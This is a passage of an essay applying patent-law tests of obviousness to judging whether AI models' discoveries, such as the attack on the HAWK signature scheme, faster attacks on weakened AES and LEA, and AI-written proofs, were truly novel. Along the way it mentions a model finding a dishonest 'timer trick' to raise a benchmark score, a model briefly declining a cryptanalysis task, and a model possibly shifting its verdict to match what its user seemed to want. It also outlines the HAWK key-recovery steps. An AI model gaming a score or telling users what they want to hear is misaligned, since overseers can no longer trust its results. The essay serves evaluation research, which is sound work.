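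The tries may not be independent either, since every copy of a model has the same blind spots. Suppose there are ten reasonable ways to word a task, and the reference model finds the strategy in 30% of tries with one wording and never with the other nine. Its average success rate is 3%. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and uses it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead uses each wording ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. Spreading the tries over several wordings requires no more tries and is a much fairer test, provided that none of the wordings contains a hint.

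### Move 37

The board game Go provides an early case of a machine estimating what people would do. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players conventionally avoided at that stage. Some commentators first thought it was a mistake.

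DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks on games between strong human players to predict a person's next move. David Silver, who led the project, later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The program chose the move anyway, based on its games against itself and its search through possible continuations.

The human-trained network served much the same purpose as a reference model. It had learned from the record of human play and gave a probability directly, so nobody had to run thousands of trials. Its estimate puts the move in the bottom row of the table, where 10,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success.

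But the network's figure estimates what players would do, not what they could do. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked this one about 30 times as often as the network predicted a human would. Placing a stone there took no ingenuity. Players had no reason to do it, and convention gave them a reason not to, which patent lawyers would call teaching away.

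It also reflected what players typically did during games, not what an expert might conclude after studying the position for a week. Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000, and he won that game. An exceptional player can therefore find a move that ordinary strong players would be very unlikely to play.

### When everything becomes obvious

Abbott expects the bar for inventive step to keep rising until patents disappear. "To a superintelligent AI, everything will be obvious," according to the abstract of a chapter in Abbott's book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). This doesn't trouble Abbott much, since businesses can succeed without patents and cheap invention needs less encouragement. The blog Written Description found that answer unsatisfying and doubted the premise, because machines may be better at some tasks without having all the skills needed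 for innovation.

A rising bar makes sense for patents, because whether an invention deserves a monopoly depends on present conditions. But it makes AI progress harder to measure. Suppose four successive models find a certain attack in 1%, 3%, 9% and 27% of tries, and evaluators always compare the newest model with the one before. Given 100 tries, each older model would probably have found the attack too, so no release would seem to have done anything non-obvious, even though the success rate rose 27-fold.

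A fixed reference model would show the whole rise in capability. But after a few years, nearly everything interesting that a new model does would be beyond it, so the test would no longer separate a remarkable result from an ordinary one. Evaluators could keep one old model to measure long-term change and use a recent one to judge what each release adds.

Which recent model to use as the reference depends on what evaluators want to know. If they want to know whether a release gives attackers something they could not already get, Gurgula's standard fits best, and the reference should be the strongest publicly available model. If they want to know what ordinary practitioners could have done, the reference should be the tools those practitioners actually use, as in Romm's standard. Where several models qualify, Abbott's rule that all of them must find the invention obvious would be too lenient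 for security work. An attacker needs only one model that works, so one model's success should be enough to count the invention as obvious.

To rerun the test as of an earlier date, evaluators would also need to archive the prompts, tools and search archive from that date along with the model. People keep finding better prompts and building better tools for old models, so the same weights may produce an exploit in 2027 that they didn't produce in 2026.

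## What outside evidence shows that a result was not obvious?

A judge can look at what real people did before and after the invention, as well as what an imagined skilled person, or a machine run in that person's place, would do. If capable engineers worked on a problem for ten years and failed, the solution probably wasn't obvious, however simple it looks afterwards. Such facts are the objective evidence in the fourth *Graham* inquiry. Similar facts exist for AI results, such as failed attacks on a cipher or a second laboratory with the same proof.

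### What courts accept

| Evidence | Which way it points | Why hindsight affects it less | Link to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-felt need | Not obvious | The need was on record before the invention | The claimed feature meets the need, and nothing earlier did |
| Failure of others | Not obvious | People failed without knowing the answer | They were after the same result |
| Unexpected results | Not obvious | Anyone can compare the result with earlier predictions | The surprise comes from what separates the claim from the closest prior art |
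| Expert disbelief | Not obvious | Experts voiced their doubts before they saw it work | The doubts concern the claimed solution |
| Commercial success | Not obvious | Buyers don't care how hard the invention was | Sales come from the claimed feature and not from advertising |
| Simultaneous invention | Obvious | Others got there without seeing the invention | They independently reached the same invention at about the same time |

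Lawyers call the link in the last column the "nexus", and American courts have become strict about it. *Fox Factory v. SRAM* (2019) concerned a bicycle chainring praised for holding the chain in place. The Federal Circuit would not presume that the praise was due to the claimed invention, because the chainring also had important features that the claim didn't mention. Ni explains that courts presume the link only if the product has the claimed features and is "coextensive" with them.

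In 1983 the Federal Circuit wrote that objective evidence may often be the most convincing evidence in the record, but it has since said that such evidence rarely outweighs a strong technical case for obviousness. Ni cites a study of early decisions after *KSR* in which most of the patent owners who succeeded with such evidence had relied on unexpected results.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, published in 2022, that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. They entered it in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the candidates still in the competition after 18 months of evaluation. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic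 weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

HAWK hides its secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. The public key describes the grid in scrambled form, and the secret key unscrambles it. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, proved that an attacker who knew one extra symmetry of the scrambled grid, beyond a few trivial ones, could recover the key by solving a problem of half the size. They did not know how to find such a symmetry. The attack does, in three steps, which Straznickas and Weis set out in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*:

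1. Use the public key to write down equations that the hidden symmetry must satisfy. Their solutions form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original.
2. Find the shortest vectors in the new lattice with a method adapted from earlier work by the cryptographer Léo Ducas. One of them gives the symmetry.
3. Turn the symmetry into a working key with van Gent and Pulles's method.

The main novelty is in the first step. The number system behind HAWK has three basic mirror symmetries. Earlier attacks of this kind had used only complex conjugation, while the model used one of the other two.

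For HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108, which is still far too many for any computer. But the program took a few hours on one server to recover keys for HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had published as a target for attackers.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and gave mostly organisational advice. Two copies of the model found the key idea together, after one of them had rejected it as infeasible.

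Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, before the public announcement. An outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours, according to the security vendor Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers had also confirmed the attack. Larger keys would have restored the lost security, but small signatures were HAWK's main attraction.

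### Had anyone really tried?

HAWK's survival through two years of expert review seems to be evidence of failure of others, but published attempts are better evidence because they show who tried and how. A review period doesn't set how many hours reviewers work, and some may have spent their time on other candidates.

Several teams examined HAWK's security. In 2024 a team led by Luo found a symmetry that broke one of HAWK's security assumptions, which the designers then amended. In June 2025, Chevignard and Mureau (2025), in *Ideally HAWKward*, examined whether a successful attack on a related problem would carry over to HAWK, and concluded that it would require searching an impractically large set. A year later Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) published an attack that they believed would run in polynomial time, which would have broken HAWK completely.

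In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing that attack over two days with the help of AI models. When the dimension doubled from 8 to 16, a quantity that governs how many attempts the attack needs rose about 360-fold, far more than the argument allowed. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that they had miscounted. All these specialists were trying to break HAWK or the problem beneath it, so their failures are reasonably linked to the claim.

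However, there were few specialists. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, argues that too few people have analysed problems of this kind to rule out better attacks. NIST had called HAWK's security assumptions "relatively novel", according to a post in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). Candidates also fail late in these competitions fairly often. Anthropic mentions an earlier candidate, SIKE, which was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

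The case for long-felt need is weaker. Courts date the need from when somebody identifies the problem and people begin trying to solve it. Van Gent and Pulles asked in print in 2025 which symmetries are easy to compute, and the answer came about a year later. Ni cites a drug case in which a three-year-old need was too recent to overcome strong evidence of obviousness.

A cash prize is better evidence that people had a reason to try. In 2023 and 2024, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered money for breaking versions of McEliece, another encryption scheme. Each puzzle had a number indicating how much work a brute-force search would take, and the highest number anyone solved before the deadline was 83. In 2026, Saarinen solved number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop, using a method that came out of experiments with AI.

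The failures of 2024 still don't prove that this method was non-obvious in 2026. It extends an attack that other researchers had published since then, so the earlier contestants lacked one of its main components. Evaluators should count only the failures of people who had roughly the same prior art. Saarinen's method also works only for certain versions of McEliece and did not break the standardised version.

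Old software flaws are harder to interpret. cryptonewz's *Anthropic's Mythos AI could have major implications for DeFi* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found long-hidden flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and core parts of Linux. People had tested these widely used programs for years, but a flaw's age shows only how long it existed. A twenty-year-old mistake in a file that nobody reads does not count as a failure of others. An old flaw does count if records show that skilled people reviewed the file, or that testing software ran the faulty line many times without detecting anything.

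### Doubt and surprise

The best evidence in the HAWK case may be expert disbelief. Van Gent and Pulles wrote that people believed it was difficult to construct another symmetry without solving the underlying problem. They took their own theorem as evidence for this, since an easy symmetry would make HAWK much weaker, but added that the problem might be easier than people assumed. Under American law, a combination is obvious only if a skilled person would have had both a reason to try it and a reasonable expectation of success. A skilled person who read their paper would have had an excellent reason to look for a symmetry but little reason to expect to find one.

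Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers knew most of the attack's ingredients well, and Cryptography Engineering finds no fundamentally new mathematics in it. But as in *KSR*, that alone doesn't make the combination obvious. Pulles helped design HAWK and co-wrote the paper that explained what a new symmetry would do. If someone that well placed did not find the attack, it was probably not obvious to human specialists.

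The second attack that Anthropic announced that day was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. At first Claude wouldn't work on the problem, writing that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas, and some days later Claude found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

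If a human expert had written beforehand that the idea would probably fail, a court would count that in the inventor's favour. The same prediction from a model is weaker evidence, because it may only repeat a common opinion from the training data. It can also stop the model from attempting the problem, so anyone who runs Abbott's reproducibility test should check whether a model that failed had made a serious attempt.

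When judging unexpected results, courts prefer a difference in kind to a difference in degree. The AES attack is faster but still needs about 2^89 operations, along with 2^105 messages that the victim has encrypted at the attacker's request, so nobody could carry it out. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, is more impressive by this standard because people can run it, unlike the best earlier attack, which needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The new attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer.

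The patent scholar Mark Lemley would limit this kind of evidence. Ni reports his argument that a spectacular result doesn't make something inventive if ordinary scientists had a reason to try it and correctly expected it to work. The same caution applies when a company runs a model against every cipher on a list and announces the most surprising success.

### Two proofs on the same day

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post from that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof-checking program Lean. The problem is an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas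 differ only in some plus and minus signs. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant, but the proofs show that no method can compute the permanent using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

Mathematicians failed to prove the result for nearly fifty years, which suggests that it was far from obvious. But two proofs appeared on one day, so it was probably within reach of any leading laboratory by then. Both can be true if the laboratories had recently gained something that earlier mathematicians lacked. Ni reports Lemley's version of this argument, that simultaneous invention can override long-felt need after an "exogenous shock" such as AI. The shock makes it easy for everybody to do what nobody could do before, so whoever does it first deserves no patent.

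In AI evaluation, though, evaluators often want to measure the new tool itself. The old failures show that the models of late 2026 could do something that people had been unable to do. The second proof shows that this ability was not unique to one company, which is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic's model went beyond what its competitors could do.

The two proofs may be less independent than they look. A release date is weak evidence of when a model found a proof, since a company with an unpublished proof has a strong reason to release it when a rival releases one. Learning that a problem has been solved is also a hint. In *AI #170*, thezvi reports that after OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, someone at Anthropic tried the problem on Mythos, which also solved it, sometimes by the same argument. But whoever ran that test already knew that a solution existed and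 that the conjecture was false.

A cleaner case comes from quantum cryptography. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* recounts how a doctoral student, Yao-Ting Lin, received a draft proof the same afternoon he heard about a second one in a meeting. Both groups had used AI, and Lin then put them in touch. Anne Broadbent, who works in the field, said she would normally give this kind of work to graduate students. Like the two proofs arriving together, her remark is evidence of obviousness, because it suggests that the problem needed time more than unusual talent.

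Several researchers also attacked HAWK at about the same time. Qtonic Quantum Research Team describes a weaker attack that another researcher had produced with GPT-5.6 by a different mathematical route, in a draft dated July 17. On July 30, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) published a third attack in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. For HAWK-512, the best earlier method of this type had to find shortest vectors in 513 dimensions. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduced this to 385, and Anthropic's attack reduced it to 257. Mureau and Pellet-Mary's summary compares their result only with the earlier 513, which suggests that they worked separately from Anthropic.

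Whether this was simultaneous invention depends on how broadly the claim is defined. Within a few weeks, three groups found attacks that substantially weaken HAWK, but only one group found an attack in 257 dimensions that uses the neglected mirror symmetry.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Security researchers measured something close to simultaneous invention before AI models were useful for finding software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of about 200 exploits for previously unknown flaws and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated the figure at 15% to 20%, based on more than 4,300 reported flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software.

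The gap probably comes partly from which flaws each team counted. People who collect exploits want flaws that will stay secret, while many people look for mistakes in popular browsers. By either count, most flaws had no second finder within a year, so if another person reports a model's discovery a week later, that is fairly strong evidence that the discovery was within ordinary reach. The lack of such a report is much weaker evidence that it was not.

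An evaluator could apply this to a batch of flaws. Suppose a model finds 50, the evaluator reports them privately, and the maintainers record how many are also reported by somebody else within a year. If 10 are, the model's discoveries are about as easy to find as ordinary ones. If none are, the true rate could still be almost 6% (1 − 0.05^(1/50)), so the result wouldn't show that the model's flaws are harder to find than those in Ablon and Bogart's collection. The maintainers will fix most flaws long before the year is over, which ends the experiment early, and leaving them unfixed to continue it would put users at risk.

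Rediscovery rates from 2017 probably also underestimate current rates, because many people can now give the same model the same program, and they will tend to find the same mistakes.

### How much sooner did it arrive?

*The Inducement Standard of Patentability* (Abramowicz and Duffy, 2011) proposed taking the Supreme Court's remark in *Graham* literally and making the need for a patent incentive the test of obviousness. A court would ask what people would have produced without the prospect of a patent, rather than what a skilled person could have thought of. Most scholars had considered the incentive question right in theory but too hard to answer in practice.

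Abramowicz and Duffy point out that the Court didn't say how soon an invention would have to appear without patents to be denied one. Almost any invention would appear eventually, so almost nothing would deserve a patent if there were no time limit, while almost everything would if only inventions that would have appeared immediately were excluded. They conclude that a patent can sometimes be justified even if it only makes an invention appear sooner. The public gets the invention earlier but pays higher prices later, during years when the invention would have existed anyway.

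For an exploit, one can ask how much sooner it arrived because of the model, rather than because of a patent. Rediscovery rates allow a rough estimate. If others find a fraction r of such flaws each year, and the rate stays constant, the average wait for a second finder is −1/ln(1 − r) years. The wait is about 17 years at 5.7% and about four and a half years at 20%. If AI tools raised the rate to 50%, the wait would fall to about 17 months.

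These waits are probably more useful to a defender than a verdict on obviousness, because a criminal can profit from a secret flaw until somebody else finds and repairs it. But they are a poor measure of ingenuity. Twenty years may pass before a second person finds a trivial mistake in a program that nobody examines, while several teams may be only weeks from finding the same brilliant attack on a famous cipher.

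The length of the lead also depends on what it is measured against. Without Anthropic's model, OpenAI would still have produced a proof of VP ≠ VNP the same day, but without any AI models the proof might have taken decades. HAWK would have faced a weaker attack within weeks, from a person using GPT-5.6 or from Mureau and Pellet-Mary, but nobody knows how long the stronger attack would have taken. An evaluator who reports a lead should therefore say whether it is over rival models or over people working without AI models.

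## How reliable are judgments of obviousness?

Someone still has to weigh the evidence of failed attempts, expert doubts and rival discoveries, and decide whether a result was obvious. For that verdict to work as a measurement, two competent judges assessing the same result should usually agree, and irrelevant factors should not change their answers. Patent decisions often fail both requirements. AI models would be much cheaper judges, but trials so far have not shown that they are better.

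### What one extra sentence does

A judge must decide what a skilled person would have thought before the invention existed, but has already seen the invention. People who know a result tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports the first experiment on this bias in patent decisions. People acting as jurors read about a technical field, its prior art and the problem an inventor was working on, all adapted from real patents challenged in court. One group then judged whether a solution would have been obvious. A second group answered the same question after reading one more sentence, which revealed the invention.

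Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* reports that, for a product that teaches baseball skills, 34% of people who had not seen the invention said "obvious", compared with 71% of those who had. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. In a follow-up experiment, Mandel also varied whether the prior art contained an explicit suggestion to combine the earlier sources. Zura's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) reports that, among people who had not seen the invention, the suggestion raised the share who said "obvious" only from 42% to 49%. Seeing the invention raised it from 42% to 71% without the suggestion, and from 49% to 85% with it. This effect was several times that of the suggestion, which the law treats as strong evidence of obviousness.

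Mandel tried telling people to resist. Some participants got a warning about hindsight based on the instructions that judges really give to juries. Others got the *Graham* inquiries, or the "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" rule from the pedal case. None of these significantly reduced the bias. The participants who called an invention obvious after seeing it were also more confident than those who had not seen it, according to Zura's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?*

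Warnings against hindsight have also worked poorly elsewhere in law. Kamin and Rachlinski, in *Determining Liability in Hindsight*, asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost, but most of those who knew about the flood found the city negligent. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 57.7% held the city liable without an instruction against hindsight and 56% with one. However, Stallard and Worthington, in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, had more success when the defence lawyer argued against hindsight in a videotaped closing speech. An advocate who explains how things looked at the time may be more persuasive than a judge who reads out a rule.

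Mandel's experiments do not show which group was right. People who had not seen the invention may only have meant that they could not think of a solution, and they were not engineers. Learning from an outcome can also be reasonable. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be real evidence of a bad decision, and by the same reasoning a solution that somebody found was at least possible to find. But Section 103 concerns a date when nobody had found it, and a shift of 30 points or more after one sentence is hard to defend as careful inference.

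### Examiners, judges and offices

Professionals should do better than mock jurors, since they have training and see many cases, but the improvement seems to be small. Mandel cites a review of hindsight research that found the bias was only 0.2 standard deviations smaller in people familiar with the task.

Mandel also collected American decisions up to the end of 2015 to see how often one decision-maker disagreed with the last. In 37 of 100 appeals against an examiner's finding of obviousness, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board decided, on the same evidence, that at least some of the claims were not obvious. Mandel points out that the figure would have been 50 if both had tossed coins. The Federal Circuit disagreed with the Board much less often, reversing 10% of 41 such decisions.

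Neither figure is an error rate. Applicants choose which rejections to appeal, and a case counted as a reversal even if only some of its claims survived. With a sample of 100 cases, the 37% is consistent with a true rate between about 28% and 47%. The 10% may understate the Board's errors, because many bad cases had already dropped out or been settled in the applicant's favour, and because the court may defer to the Board.

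Disagreement looks even greater in challenges to granted patents. The Board found the invention obvious in 79 of 100 challenges, while trial courts did so in 42 of 100. One chief judge of the Federal Circuit called the Board a "death squad" for patents. But a challenger can bring prior art that the examiner never saw, as KSR did with Asano's pedal, and the courts demand stronger proof than the Board does. Much of the gap may therefore reflect different evidence and rules.

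*Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (2021), by de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, makes a fairer comparison by using ordinary applications for inventions whose applicants sought patents in several countries. Comparing decisions across countries let the researchers separate offices with a low standard from offices that misapplied their own. They estimated that fewer than 10% of the patents each office granted fell below that office's own standard. This is reassuring for everyday cases, though examiners in different countries can often read each other's search reports, so their decisions are not fully independent.

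Judgments of obviousness also depend on the time available. Frakes and Wasserman found that American patent examiners get fewer hours per application as they are promoted, and that they then search less, make fewer obviousness rejections and grant more patents. An evaluation team that spends a week on its first surprising exploit and ten minutes on its fiftieth will probably also search less and accept more exploits as non-obvious.

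The standard can also drift while its wording stays the same. *Not So Obvious After All* describes a Federal Circuit that found almost nothing obvious before *KSR*. *Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman, 2019) reports that findings of obviousness rose substantially after that ruling, more in the trial courts than on appeal. By Mandel's count, both levels of court had returned to roughly their old pattern after 2013. Anyone comparing verdicts on AI models from different years would need the new panel to rejudge the old cases.

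### AI models as judges

Ikoma and Mitamura (2025), in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, built a test from US patent office files. Each case paired a claim with the passages that an examiner had cited against it. Half the claims were originals that the examiner had rejected because the cited document already disclosed them, and half were versions that the applicant had amended and the office had accepted. The model had to classify each claim as rejected or accepted, so random guessing would be right half the time.

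Llama 3 70B, the best model that was given the prior art passages, was right 62% of the time. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time when given only the claim. Novelty depends on the prior art, so GPT-4o must have relied on something else, possibly length. Amended claims in the collection were on average about twice as long as the originals, and Ikoma and Mitamura balanced the lengths in the training data but not in the main test set. A model that judges claims by whether they look like accepted ones would be easy to fool with a well-written claim.

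Llama was also much better at recognising novel claims (92%) than known ones (33%). Ikoma and Mitamura read 20 of its explanations and found six wrong verdicts, all on known claims that it had called novel. In three of them, it had missed something that the earlier document implied but did not state. This mistake is easy to make with exploits, because a known trick can easily reappear under another name. One of the researchers tried 20 cases by hand and got 12 right, so the extracts may not contain enough information for anyone to do well. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones may score higher, but higher scores on a test that a model can pass without reading the prior art would not show that they had learned to judge novelty.

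Obviousness is harder to judge than novelty, and there is less evidence on it. Perritt asked Claude whether a granted patent on a liquid-crystal display was obvious, and told it to find its own prior art. The display refreshed its image in three bands, with the boundaries broken up like a mosaic to hide them from viewers. Claude answered that the patent would probably survive, but it had considered only the documents the patent cited, so Perritt told it to look further. Claude ran several searches and concluded that the patent was probably obvious.

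New evidence is a good reason to change a verdict, but Claude relied partly on publications from 2005, which can't count against a patent it had itself dated to November 2002. Two days earlier, it had found another patent obvious because of a document filed three days too late. It also dismissed the mosaic in the 2002 patent as a mere design choice that solved a known problem, but cited the patent itself as evidence of the problem. Unless others already knew that visible boundaries were a problem, Claude was reasoning backwards from the invention.

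Perritt concludes that Claude's work came close to an examiner's, provided that somebody checks it. The format was certainly close, with a section for each *Graham* inquiry. But one patent cannot show how often the verdicts are right, and Claude may have inferred from the second prompt that its user wanted a different answer. A simple control would be to give the second prompt to a model that has just said "obvious". If the model then finds reasons to say "not obvious", the prompt is influencing the verdict.

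Larger and more recent evidence comes from a related kind of judgment. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) describes a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

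TASTE measures the quality of research ideas, not their novelty, and a proposal can be excellent without being new. It is still relevant because judging obviousness also requires expertise and has no answer key. The test has only 92 pairs, so a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and even the best score is weak evidence of skill. The tested models come from a period in which AI has proved famous conjectures, so skill at producing results evidently does not guarantee skill at judging them.

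### Hiding the answer

The easiest way to counter hindsight bias is for evaluators to write down, before a test, which strategies they expect, how likely they think each one is, and what will count as a match. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* describes written lists of possible outcomes as hard to use in a trial, but evaluators can write theirs before any outcome exists.

A dated list of predictions stops people from claiming afterwards that they saw something coming, but it does not settle what a skilled person would have found obvious. An entry such as "the model will find some way to cheat" would also cover almost anything. It might help to count an entry only if a programmer could have used it to build a check for the strategy, and to have someone who did not write the list decide.

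The judges need to give their verdict on obviousness before they see the result. For this reason, Mandel recommends in *Patently Non-Obvious II* that the patent office split its decision into two stages, and he had earlier proposed the same for juries. Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes a version that the English judge Lord Justice Arnold proposed for expert witnesses. The expert first says what was common knowledge in the field, then sees the prior art and a problem and says which steps would have been obvious. Only then does the expert see the patent.

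This would be easy to adapt to the timer trick. An evaluator could give five performance engineers the original task and code, and ask each to list every way they can think of to get a high score, including dishonest ones. Then the evaluator could show them the trick among several others, some of which don't work, and ask how likely each is to succeed. The first answers would show whether the engineers would have thought of the trick, and the second whether they would have had a reasonable expectation of success.

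Blind judging is the best supported of the remedies because it removes the information that caused the shift in Mandel's experiments. But the wording of the problem can still give the answer away, as it can with a reference model, and an engineer who doesn't list the trick in an hour might have found it in a day. A panel also can't be blind to a famous result. Every cryptographer who could judge the HAWK attack, for example, has probably read about it. Using a model whose training ended before the attack was published avoids this problem.

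Some people would rather correct the verdict for hindsight bias afterwards. Mondaq's *That Invention Is Not Obvious* uses a hindsight study to argue that an examiner who thinks a claim is 51% likely to be obvious should lower that figure to about 33%. But the size of the bias varied across Mandel's scenarios and is unknown for a new exploit, so an average correction could make a particular verdict worse.

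### Adding more judges

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but makes the verdict less reliable if they share a bias. In Mandel's baseball scenario, participants said "obvious" 34% of the time before seeing the invention and 71% of the time afterwards. If five such participants voted independently, a majority would say "obvious" 22% of the time before seeing the invention and 85% of the time afterwards. Evaluators should therefore blind the judges before adding more of them.

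They should also report how much the judges agreed. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything obvious will agree most of the time by accident. A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce. Suppose two raters judge 50 strategies, with these results:

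| | Rater B: obvious | Rater B: not obvious |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: obvious** | 36 | 5 |
| **Rater A: not obvious** | 5 | 4 |

Raters A and B agree on 40 of the 50 strategies, or 80%. Each calls 41 of them obvious, or 82%, so they would agree by chance (0.82 × 0.82) + (0.18 × 0.18) = 0.705 of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or about 0.32. This low figure is a reasonable cause for concern, because the strategies judged not obvious are the ones of most interest to readers, and Rater B agreed with only four of the nine that Rater A put in that group.

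If the raters had agreed on 20 obvious and 20 non-obvious strategies and disagreed on the other ten, with each rater calling five of them obvious, the raw agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.60. Because kappa depends on the mix of cases, evaluators should publish the whole table with it. The Stanford team that scored research proposals could not have calculated kappa for their human ratings of obviousness, since only one person rated each proposal.

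Ten copies of one model miss the same things, so they do not count as ten independent raters. Models from different companies make a better panel, although they were trained on much of the same text and may share its biases. The most informative comparison is between the models' judgments and those of people who judged blind.

### Is the vagueness a fault?

Better procedures cannot remove all the disagreement, because neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has said how large a step must be before it stops being obvious. Judge Learned Hand called the older requirement of "invention" "as fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague a phantom" as any in the law. In *The Non-Obvious Problem*, Mandel thinks the description still fits today's standard and that the vagueness does harm even if judges are right on average.

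The argument depends on small advances being much more common than great ones. Suppose 90 of 100 inventions are ordinary and 10 are not, and judges misclassify one in five of each kind. They will pass 18 ordinary inventions and 8 good ones, so more than two thirds of the patents will go to inventions that did not deserve them. Similarly, if most of a batch of AI outputs are routine, many of those an unreliable judge calls remarkable will be routine too.

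Oppenheimer, in *The Artificial Intelligence Solution to the Patent Obviousness Problem*, argues that unpredictable obviousness decisions harm inventors. The patent office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, often before it has decided, so an inventor must give up a trade secret without knowing whether a patent will follow. Obviousness was the ground for 39% of the office's claim rejections in the year to February 2024. Oppenheimer proposes AI tools to make these decisions more objective and predictable. A fixed model with a fixed prompt might well be more predictable, but it would also repeat the same mistakes in every case.

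Courts have defended the vagueness as flexibility. In *KSR* the Supreme Court asked for an "expansive and flexible" approach, and *The Layers of Obviousness in Patent Law* (Fromer, 2008) explains that the test has to suit very different technologies and industries. The Court had admitted in *Graham* that people would not always agree about what is obvious, but thought the difficulty no worse than in negligence cases. Mandel replies that negligence has a definition and a large body of precedent about industry customs and safety rules. It is also easier for jurors to judge as a reasonable person would than as a geneticist would.

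The pedal case shows why courts are wary of fixed rules. The appeals court's strict rule made the outcome easier to predict, but it protected a combination that the Supreme Court considered obvious. Courts need a test that can cover doorknobs, drugs and software for decades. The legal test's vagueness is mostly a drawback for evaluators. They usually have one kind of task and one purpose, so they can set a threshold before each study and change it for the next.

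Mandel suggests defining obviousness by how probable the invention was for a skilled person working on the problem, so that an invention with a 75% chance would be more obvious than one with a 25% chance. Evaluators can estimate this probability by running a reference model many times. They would still have to choose a cut-off, but everyone could see what it was.

Judges may sometimes seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. Fromer notes that courts have never settled whether the idea must be non-obvious or whether making it work also counts. Mandel would separate three cases by what made each invention hard. With Post-it notes, the hard part was thinking of them. An HIV vaccine is easy to think of, but nobody knows how to make one. With Edison's light bulb, others had tried the same general approach, and the hard part was finding a filament that lasted. The HAWK attack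 resembles the vaccine, because the goal was already in print and the model supplied a way to reach it. One judge could rate the goal and call the attack obvious, while another rates the method and calls it brilliant. An evaluator who asks about the goal and the method separately might find that the two judges agree.

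## What would the test add to dangerous-capability evaluations?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the word "novel" in their rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the High level for biology and chemistry covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic training create "known" threats. The Critical level covers a model that could help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or one that, with the right tools and equipment, could make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has committed to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so whether a threat counts as novel could determine whether development stops.

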